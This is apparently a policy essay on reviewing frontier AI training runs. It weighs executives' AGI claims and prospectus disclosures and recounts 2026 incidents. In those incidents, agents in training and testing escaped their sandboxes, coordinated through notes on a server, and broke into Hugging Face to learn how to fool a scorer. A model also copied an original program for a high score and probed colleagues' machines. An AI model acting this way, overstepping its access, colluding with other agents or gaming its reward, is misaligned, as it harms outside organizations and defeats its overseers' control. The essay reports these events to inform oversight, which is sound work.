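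The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software it uses to connect every company's model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

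A week earlier, Nvidia had shown how much such software can affect a score. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a memory that persisted when the model's working context filled up, and a supervisor program that redirected the model when it got stuck in a loop. The score rose from about 30% to 100% without any change to the model. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, so the result was not a perfect score on the benchmark.

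Even the lower of Astra's scores is about twice Claude Opus 5's score in the foundation's July tests, so OpenAI did have a real advance to announce. Whether it was a step to AGI depends partly on whether the surrounding software counts. For a safety review, the software does count, because a user or someone who stole the model could add it too. But a developer can write that software after training ends, so a reviewer who examined only the plan for Astra's training run could have missed much of what the finished system could do.

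OpenAI also chose which results to show. GDPval, a test it published in September 2025, covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and is closer to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter than puzzle games are. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found no GDPval score in the launch announcement or the accompanying safety document, but concedes that a missing score doesn't disprove the claim.

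### Targets for automating research

In August 2026 Pachocki described the unreleased Astra as the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had aimed to have by September, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). On 29 September Altman told OpenAI's developer conference, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built one. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

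OpenAI's forecast is the most impressive in the record because the company named a month well in advance and met that deadline. However, OpenAI also wrote the definition and judged the result itself. Its target for March 2028 is an autonomous researcher, and success will be harder to exaggerate because such a system should not need people to step in when it fails.

A target like this is also more relevant to safety than a date for AGI. If OpenAI is on course to meet its 2028 target, its models will do a growing share of the work on each run in 2027, and people will have less time to understand one model before it helps build the next. A regulator can ask OpenAI how much of the work on its next run AI will do, but it would need to ask Anthropic and Google too, whether or not they had set a target.

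### What insiders know and what they gain

The best reason to listen to executives is that they see results months before anyone else. TIME's reporters watched Astra before customers could use it, and OpenAI's staff had worked with it for longer.

Executives also know how much computation they are about to have. OpenAI said when it launched Astra that it had used more than 100,000 processors at its Texas site for its largest training run ever. By then it was too late for outsiders to use the number to anticipate the run. Anthropic has told investors more in advance. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expects this December. Outsiders can estimate from this that Anthropic's next runs could be very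 large, even if they don't know what Amodei thinks about AGI.

Executives have other reasons to talk about AGI. Futurism noted that Altman's confident statement of January 2025 suited a company whose business depended on raising more and more money for computing. Recruitment is another reason. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman was asked how OpenAI had attracted so many good researchers in its early days, and he answered that "the pitch was just come build AGI". Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That may be a good purpose, but language chosen for that effect is not a neutral estimate.

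Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. He replied in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that "some of the things just can be verified now", while others depend on the future and will sometimes prove wrong. That is a fair reply, but the claims that can be verified now are usually test results, which a regulator could use without the forecast.

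Altman has also taken back a claim within days. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces both remarks, along with his view that AGI still required many medium-sized breakthroughs. In another conversation, quoted by Windows Central, he described a "fuzzy period" in which people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. He may well be right, but a law that requires a review needs a clearer trigger than that.

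A statement made from these motives can still be true. The motives matter because they are always present. An executive raising money before a dangerous run is usually raising money before an ordinary one too, and will be tempted to say much the same thing both times.

### Forecasters outside the companies

Outside forecasters have less commercial interest in AGI predictions than developers do, but they also have less information. On 26 July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The dates are four years apart because the two questions have different criteria.

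The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, was 2047. The institute set a high bar for AGI, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

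Hassabis expects AGI around 2028 or 2029, while the median expert on this panel expects it two decades later. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI, and part may come from the outsiders being wrong. The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to keep listening to insiders.

The AI Futures Project forecasts mainly by extending trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a model trained a year after its predecessor should handle tasks six to eight times as long. The trend may break, but anyone can use it to estimate what a planned run from any company will produce, which a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2029 doesn't allow.

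### Statements to investors

Anthropic filed a public prospectus in late October. A prospectus might seem to deserve more trust than an essay because a company can be sued more easily for lying in one. Under American law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the company's registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out an important fact. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, whereas someone who sues over a misleading speech or essay usually does.

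But this liability mostly pushes a company towards listing more dangers. Investors who lose money can complain that Anthropic failed to mention a risk, while hardly anyone sues over a warning about a disaster that never happened. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's 93 pages are still a lot, at 28% of the document, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX. That length may reflect the caution of Anthropic's lawyers as much as the danger of its next model.

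Anthropic's sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" attracted the most attention, but it is weak evidence about the company's next training run because Anthropic gives no probability and doesn't specify a run.

Its narrower admissions are more useful, especially those that make the company look worse. In the confidential draft, Anthropic wrote that models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also said that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training that may go unnoticed until after release, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported. A company that sells itself on safety gains little by volunteering this. Anthropic's disclosure of its pretraining delay, reported by Hindustan Times, is better still, because it is a fact about one run that somebody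 could check. (American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened, so the law gives companies a reason to be candid about past events, including the security incidents that Anthropic also disclosed.)

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic uses its prospectus to play down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company. He also reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If his reading is right, that claim is more useful to a regulator than 93 pages of warnings, because it shows what Anthropic intends to do with its next models and that it believes it has to keep going.

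### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much a statement should change a regulator's mind. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 2% of frontier runs produce a model that crosses some dangerous threshold. Companies make AGI claims before 90% of these runs, and before 60% of all the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 are dangerous and 980 are not. Companies make claims before 18 of the dangerous runs and 588 of the others, so a claim raises the chance of danger to 18 in 606, or about 3%:

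(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.60) ≈ 0.030

Now suppose companies are more careful and make claims before only 10% of ordinary runs. There would be 98 false alarms instead of 588, and the chance that a run is dangerous after a claim would be 18 in 116, or about 15.5%. Companies behave the same way before dangerous runs in both cases, so a claim is stronger evidence of danger in the second case only because they make fewer claims before ordinary runs.

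The regulator still has to decide whether the review is worth its cost. A simple rule is to review when

probability of crossing the threshold × loss if that happens × share of the risk that the review removes > cost of the review.

Assume that a review removes 10% of the risk. The table gives its expected benefit for two sizes of loss.

| What the regulator knows | Chance of crossing | Benefit if the loss is $500 billion | Benefit if the loss is $5 trillion |
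|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about claims | 2% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| The company made a claim, and claims are common | 3% | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| The company made a claim, and claims are rare before ordinary runs | 15.5% | $7.8 billion | $78 billion |

A review of documents that doesn't delay the run might cost $50 million, and it is worth doing in every row. A review that delays the run by six weeks might cost $4 billion, which is close to what Anthropic would pay SpaceX for all that computing over the same period. (The real cost could be lower, since the chips could do other work, or higher if customers left.) With a loss of $500 billion, the longer review is worthwhile only after an informative claim, but with a loss of $5 trillion, it is worthwhile for every run, regardless of what the company said.

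A company's statement should therefore change the decision only when it moves the probability across the break-even point, which is the cost of the review divided by the product of the loss and the share of risk the review removes. For the six-week review and the larger loss, that point is 0.8%. For people who think the stakes are very high, the 2% they started with is usually enough to justify the review.

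The quality of the review matters just as much. If the review removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, its benefit in the first row would fall to $1 billion even with a loss of $5 trillion, and the six-week delay would no longer be worth it. People can also reasonably object that the rule puts a dollar value on deaths and treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a certain smaller loss. Many would reject that equivalence if the enormous loss were human extinction.

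Nobody knows the true percentages, but the record suggests that such claims are frequent. Altman made striking statements about future or existing AI in February, July, August, September and December 2026, so almost any large run that OpenAI started this year would have begun within a few months of one. If a company makes such claims before practically every run, dangerous or not, a regulator can learn almost nothing from them about whether a particular run is dangerous.

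### If speaking brings a review

The example was based on the assumption that companies would keep talking about AGI as before. If a statement could delay a training run by six weeks, many companies would stop making it or would reword it.

If claims about AGI triggered a review, developers could easily avoid it by not using the term. In August 2025 Goldman had already reported that executives had dropped the term while they went on building more powerful systems, even though no law gave them a reason to drop it. Altman's remark this December about the smartest thing in the universe doesn't contain the word AGI. A regulator could add synonyms to the trigger, but lawyers would find new ones faster than the regulator could list them.

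A statement trigger also exempts companies that say nothing, which could do serious damage. In the case where claims are rare before ordinary runs, only 2 of the 884 runs without a claim are dangerous if companies are honest. That is about 0.2%, below the break-even point of 0.8%, so the exemption seems justified. But if half of the companies that would have made a claim before a dangerous run kept quiet instead, 11 of the 893 runs without a claim would be dangerous, or about 1.2%. The exemption would no longer be justified, and more than half of the dangerous runs would go unreviewed.

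A rule that discouraged candor would hurt the public too. Altman's and Amodei's forecasts may be unreliable, but they give governments and workers some idea of what the people building these systems expect. In the United States, the rule would probably also face a free-speech challenge. Securities law would keep a company with public shareholders from staying completely silent, since it can't leave important facts out of its filings. It would constrain OpenAI less, because OpenAI has yet to sell shares to the public. Altman said in September that he had no timeline for doing so.

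A better reply is to require every company to file its internal forecasts confidentially. Before any run above a certain size, the company would tell the regulator what scores it expected on a fixed set of tests and how likely it thought the model was to cross each dangerous threshold. It would have to file whatever it had said in public, so it would gain nothing by keeping quiet. Knowingly false figures would carry a penalty, as they do in a prospectus.

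The regulator could then grade the forecasts. If a developer gives 10% to each of 50 outcomes, about five should happen. If 15 do, the developer has been too optimistic about safety, and the regulator can treat its next filing with suspicion. Each filing would need many questions, because a company trains only a few flagship models a year and judging its accuracy from one prediction per run would take a decade.

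Companies would still want to understate the danger if a low forecast spared them a review. The run's planning documents would help reveal this, because researchers asking for a budget want to promise a lot. The regulator could also review a random sample of the runs with low forecasts. Employees who knew of a higher estimate would need legal protection to report it. And the regulator would have to keep the filings secure, since a rival or a share trader would pay well to see them.

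A regulator could still make modest use of public statements. When an executive says the next model will be the smartest thing in the universe, the regulator can compare the remark with the confidential filing for that model. If the company predicted only a routine improvement in the filing, either investors or the regulator should ask it to explain the discrepancy.

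## What went wrong before release in 2026, and which runs were held back

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into other organizations' computers. Both companies later held back training. Their accounts are the best evidence so far on how much harm AI agents can do before release, and on what a developer loses by waiting.

### From training runs in May to Hugging Face in July

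In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to RL training runs in May. On 8 May, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files when the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to attack an internal server that supplied software packages, but failed. On 12 May, an agent in another run, also missing a file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Agents elsewhere found such notes and began leaving their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through the server.

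By 26 May, agents in training had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not stop training the model that later led the attack until 25 July, 60 days later.

The next signs came during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it gives customers' models, to find out the most its models could do. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff linked the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7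 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not realize that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

The agents were back online on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own commands on 41 production servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and an account at a service that OpenAI has not named. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

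OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. It was about agents gaining administrator access to a computing cluster in OpenAI's research systems. Some of the agents ran on a second unreleased model, from the same family as Astra. The next day OpenAI found passwords that Hugging Face had already replaced, and realized that both companies were investigating the same attack.

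Outsiders have confirmed the July part of this account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some recognized that attacking a real company was outside their task and went ahead anyway. Others refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "Clearly unethical. We won't." The attack was pointless because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

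The evidence about May comes only from OpenAI, because METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training. It is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that the model had probed systems outside its task more and more often as training went on. Serious cases of agents sharing information without permission also rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this conduct. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. The model had picked up in training some of the habits behind the damage in July, which happened during a test.

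### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's incidents also happened during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that, according to Anthropic, three of the company's models had breached three outside organizations in evaluations dating back to April. One of the models had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic gave more detail in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Four of its models had left their test environments and entered real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, which carries a Reuters report, describes these failures as previously undisclosed, though some may be those Anthropic announced in July. Anthropic had arranged for the tests to run without web access, but an error during work with an outside partner left the environment connected to the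 internet.

In the worst case described, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk RL environments for what it said was several weeks.

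These models were doing roughly what the testers had asked them to do, which was to break into systems, but the testers had failed to separate the practice targets from real ones. That is less alarming than 700 agents organizing an attack, though it may not reassure the organizations whose systems the models entered.

Anthropic also disclosed on 25 October that Claude had bypassed a paywall, without a person's authorization, to get voter totals for the state of Georgia. The totals were already public, and a released model could do the same thing, so this incident is little help in deciding when to hold a review.

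### The training run in September

On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI got past its network isolation, gained limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot.

The agents almost certainly escaped on 20 September, although some accounts say 2 September. ITHome's report on OpenAI's 18 November post gives the 20th and says that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, which matches its resumption of RL training on 1 October. Fortune also reported in late September that agents had escaped "last weekend", which fits Sunday 20 September but not Wednesday 2 September.

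By September OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments and had attacked them to find weaknesses. The failure is evidence that a developer can inspect an environment, believe it is closed and still be wrong. But the outcome was much better than in July. The model's access was limited, there is no report of damage to anyone else's systems, and OpenAI stopped its most capable models instead of just one test.

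### Failures in internal use

OpenAI has also described misbehavior by a model its staff were using for long tasks. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when a resource was missing, the model tried to get into other machines its user was running. It also probed other employees' machines without a sound reason, but failed to get in. On another occasion, it found many stuck processes and issued a command that would have shut down everything it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it could run.

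OpenAI resumed limited internal use under new controls and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to get around them. The model was a finished system doing real work, with the ordinary access an employee might give it. Someone reviewing its training plan months earlier could hardly have predicted what it would do with stuck processes on a colleague's machine.

### What a review before the run could have caught

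The table sorts the incidents by the stage at which they happened. The last column assumes a competent review that covers the training run and its environment.

| Incident | Stage | What the model or agents reached | Time until the developer noticed | Could a pre-run review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Training | An internal server and the internet | Up to two weeks for one team; leaders learned much later | Perhaps before the runs began; very likely before they continued |
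| OpenAI, July | Testing | Hugging Face, other outside accounts and OpenAI's own cluster | Eight days from the first break-in | Only if the review also covered tests |
| Anthropic, from April | Testing | Outside organizations' systems | Not reported | No, but a check of the test connection could have |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | Limited internet access | Not reported | Perhaps, if reviewers attacked the environment |
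| OpenAI's model for long tasks | Internal use | Attempts on colleagues' machines | Not reported | No; this belongs to a review before internal use |

Only two of the five incidents happened in training, and those two caused the least known damage to outsiders. A law that required a review before training runs but let developers test the resulting model however they liked would have missed the most harmful incidents. This is a good reason for the review to also cover high-risk tests and internal use. It isn't a reason to delay the review until release, since the worst damage came from systems still inside the laboratory.

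Even for the runs in May, an inspection before training might have missed the problem. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Reviewers who read the plan would probably have approved it. They might have done better by having existing models attack the package server, but those models were weaker than the ones OpenAI was about to train.

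A review at the end of May, before the runs continued, would have had much better evidence, because by then somebody at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet from environments that were meant to be closed. Another good opportunity came on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal server. Anyone responsible for approving the restart could have asked what the agents had been doing on the server. OpenAI has since concluded that it should have responded faster to some early signs, and it is clarifying who must react to a warning and who can stop a run.

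Reviewers could also have looked at the tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks also came before the first attempt to get out in May and before Anthropic's worst test incident. A developer can count its unsolved tasks without knowing anything about the next model's abilities, and can give the model a way to stop and report a broken task.

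Better monitoring alone might have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI ran its current monitoring system over the records of the attack and found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident and knew what behavior to look for. Before July, the company had monitored many of its training runs but not these tests.

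A review at release would probably have given a misleading picture of the danger. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. People who say the finished product is what matters may be right that it was fairly safe, but Hugging Face had to deal with the version OpenAI was testing.

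### The work OpenAI stopped

On 20 July OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests. It also paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 25 July it entirely stopped the model behind the attack and the models derived from it. OpenAI had never planned to release that model, so stopping it meant losing research but not a product.

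A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyberattack ability in Astra. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, and had paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant amount of that work still had to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI moved its safety research first.

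On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to attack its research environments, repair them and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold because OpenAI first wanted to train and test smaller models, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It lifted the hold on 28 August, according to its later post "Path to Astra".

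The hold on that run was the closest OpenAI came to a pre-run review in the summer. The company had the run ready, decided what kinds of evidence it needed, and waited while it collected them. It did this before writing its September guidelines on safety cases, and no law required it to. But OpenAI chose and judged the evidence itself, and it wanted the run to go ahead. It also gave no measurable standard for the evidence in its August post, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

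The pause that began in September was broader, covering training, testing and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models, with some exceptions. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India reported the escape on 20 September as the trigger. Both accounts describe the pause as a response to models' conduct. OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room. According to ITHome, it can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, even if the research team hasn't built its own off switch.

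At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what people had authorized it to do. This supports reviews at release, because OpenAI found the problem by testing a finished model, and no training plan would have revealed it.

### Anthropic's delay

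Anthropic held back its next model before pretraining, an earlier stage than OpenAI did. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces Dario Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them has the model. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or a credible concern that one had occurred.

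The prospectus, filed five weeks before the essay, also describes a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier base model, to guard against theft of its weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic has not publicly connected this delay to the six-week one in the essay, but they are probably the same. Both concern pretraining of the next flagship model, both are attributed at least partly to protecting the weights, and the lengths are consistent.

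The dates are the main difficulty. Reuters wrote on 26 October that Anthropic had "paused training" for more than a month. If that month had already passed, the run must have been due in September, not November. It seems more likely that Anthropic had decided by late October to miss its November start, and that Amodei later gave a longer minimum and added alignment as a reason. Until Anthropic says otherwise, the two accounts are best counted as one delay.

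Some readers suspect that Anthropic gave up little by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause announced so publicly. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers away from making its models more capable. The question is fair because a developer normally has a gap between large pretraining runs. Only Anthropic's internal schedule would show how much longer this gap is, and none of the commenters could check it.

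Anthropic has shown some signs that it is serious. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Amodei has also promised to extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited internal use of another while testing continued.

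### What caused each hold

| What the developer held back | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model behind the Hugging Face attack | From 25 July | Incident |
| OpenAI: Astra work on systems below its new security standard | From 7 August, until the work met the standard | Capability finding |
| Anthropic: some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Incident |
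| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Incident and capability finding |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Incident and capability finding, followed by a raised standard |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Incident |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Finding about the model's conduct |
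| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Raised standard |
| Anthropic: general release of some advanced models | Not reported | Models fell short of the standard |

Neither company gave a timeline statement as the reason for any of these decisions. OpenAI announced its RL pause in the same month that Altman predicted AGI by the end of the year, but it attributed the pause to Hugging Face, Astra's test results and "rapid progress in our internal research".

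That last reason is partly a forecast, but an outsider could not have learned from Altman's interviews what OpenAI's researchers had seen or which run it affected.

Amodei's case is less clear-cut. He wrote in the same essay that AI had reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and that developers needed to slow down. This belief probably played some part in Anthropic's decision to raise its standard. But the immediate reason for the delay was a judgment about Anthropic's security and alignment, which somebody could in principle inspect. Amodei could have held the same beliefs about AGI and still started the run in November if he had thought the safeguards were ready.

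Only one hold was on a pretraining run, and it is also the only one that Anthropic attributes to neither an incident nor a test result. OpenAI's stops came after agents had done something wrong or a test had found a dangerous ability or a fault. A rule triggered by incidents would have led to most of the same stops at OpenAI, but no earlier.

### What waiting cost

OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published a total. The best available figure is still its estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computation, though the amount varies widely between types of work.

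Monitoring could reduce a developer's output more over a year than the pauses did. If a developer used a fixed number of chips only to run monitored models, and every 100 units of work needed another 20 for monitoring, it would get through about 83% as much work as it would without monitoring. That is equivalent to losing 61 days a year, while the two-week pause and the 11-day pause add up to 25 days. The real loss from monitoring is smaller, because training also uses chips to adjust the model, and OpenAI doesn't monitor everything. Still, the comparison suggests that occasional pauses get more attention than the lost work warrants, and that a developer trying to save money would be more tempted to cut monitoring than pauses.

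Some of the computing power that a pause frees can still be put to use. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that, according to Anthropic's draft prospectus, safety research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled people. In a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. If some of the chips set aside for pretraining go to safety research until January, the delay will support that research as well as provide time. Anthropic's smaller research projects are also continuing.

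The larger worry is falling behind rivals. Amodei considers six weeks a long time in this race, and Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and put it behind competitors. Rivals did keep releasing models. In August, while OpenAI was repairing its research systems, Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6, according to 9to5Mac. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Google's four releases in October and November overlapped with the start of Anthropic's delay.

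But the companies that paused also kept releasing models. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing that it would slow the model's development. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month in which it had originally planned to start pretraining their successor.

It is too early to tell whether the holds hurt Anthropic commercially. A model on sale in November reflects training decisions made months earlier, so a pretraining run that starts six weeks late will affect Anthropic's products in 2027. If a rival takes the lead then, people will disagree about whether the delay was to blame.

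The companies that waited bore most of these burdens themselves. But Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI stopped its training runs in May or resumed its tests in July, and it had to replace its passwords, investigate its servers and explain the break-in to its customers. A developer comparing a pause with the risk of an incident may leave out harm to others, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer.

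## What can be known before a run begins

Reviewers can't test a model before it exists, but they can inspect the systems and tasks it will be trained on. The package server that OpenAI's agents exploited in 2026 was running before the agents learned to exploit it, and staff had already written the impossible tasks. Reviewers have to predict only what the new model will be able to do and how it will behave.

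| What exists before the run | What a reviewer can ask for | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The sources, any biological sequences, and checks for material planted to corrupt the model | What the model will learn from the data |
| RL tasks and scoring | The tasks, the number no current model can solve, and a sample of high-scoring answers | Loopholes that only a stronger model will find |
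| Security of the weights | A list of who has access, and the results of practice break-ins | Whether a better-funded thief would succeed |
| Isolation | Every permitted connection, and the results of attacks by existing models | Whether the new model can get out |
| Monitoring | Its results on records of past incidents | Misconduct of a kind nobody has seen |
| Stopping rules | Who can stop the run, on what evidence, and how quickly they did so in a rehearsal | Whether they will do it when a launch is at stake |
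| The previous model | Test scores and incident records | How far the new model will differ |

Belfield also wants developers to say before training which outside evaluators will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Anyone can check that promise later. He accepts that training can bring surprises however well a company plans, so he wants the company to disclose its plan for monitoring the run as well.

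Reviewers can check some of a plan with simple arithmetic. Training computation, in FLOP, is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the number of tokens in the data. A plan for a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would complete in 35 days. If the developer has reserved the chips for 90 days, a reviewer should ask what the other 55 days are for. There may be an innocent reason, such as repairs or RL training.

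### How a scaling law works

To predict how a large run will turn out, developers use a scaling law, an equation that relates the computation in a run to the model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large body of text. A common form is

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

where C is the computation and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The numbers a and b determine how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it falls.

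Suppose a developer trains four small models, each with ten times as much computation as the one before. (These numbers are invented.) At 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the losses are 2.477, 2.281, 2.125 and 2.000. The loss falls by 0.196, then 0.156, then 0.125, each fall about a fifth smaller than the last. If the pattern holds, the next fall will be 0.100, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will end with a loss of 1.90. In the equation, this pattern corresponds to L∞ = 1.5, a ≈ 132 and b ≈ 0.097.

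Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a larger model lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.90, perplexity falls from 7.39 to 6.69. The smaller model's uncertainty about the next token is roughly equivalent to a choice among 7.39 equally likely options, and the larger model's to a choice among 6.69.

Small errors grow when a developer extrapolates. If engineers had set up the 10²⁵ run badly and it had ended at 2.010, a curve through the last three points would predict 1.925 for the big run, an error of 0.025. For a run ten times bigger still, the error would be 0.043.

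Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied how to avoid such mistakes. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. The most important factor was how thoroughly they had tuned the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that engineers choose before training. No scaling law was visible when they tried four combinations of settings at each size. The law was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these choices, so careless tuning does the most harm in the small runs. A reviewer who receives a forecast should therefore ask how many combinations of settings the developer tried for each small run.

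### From loss to particular abilities

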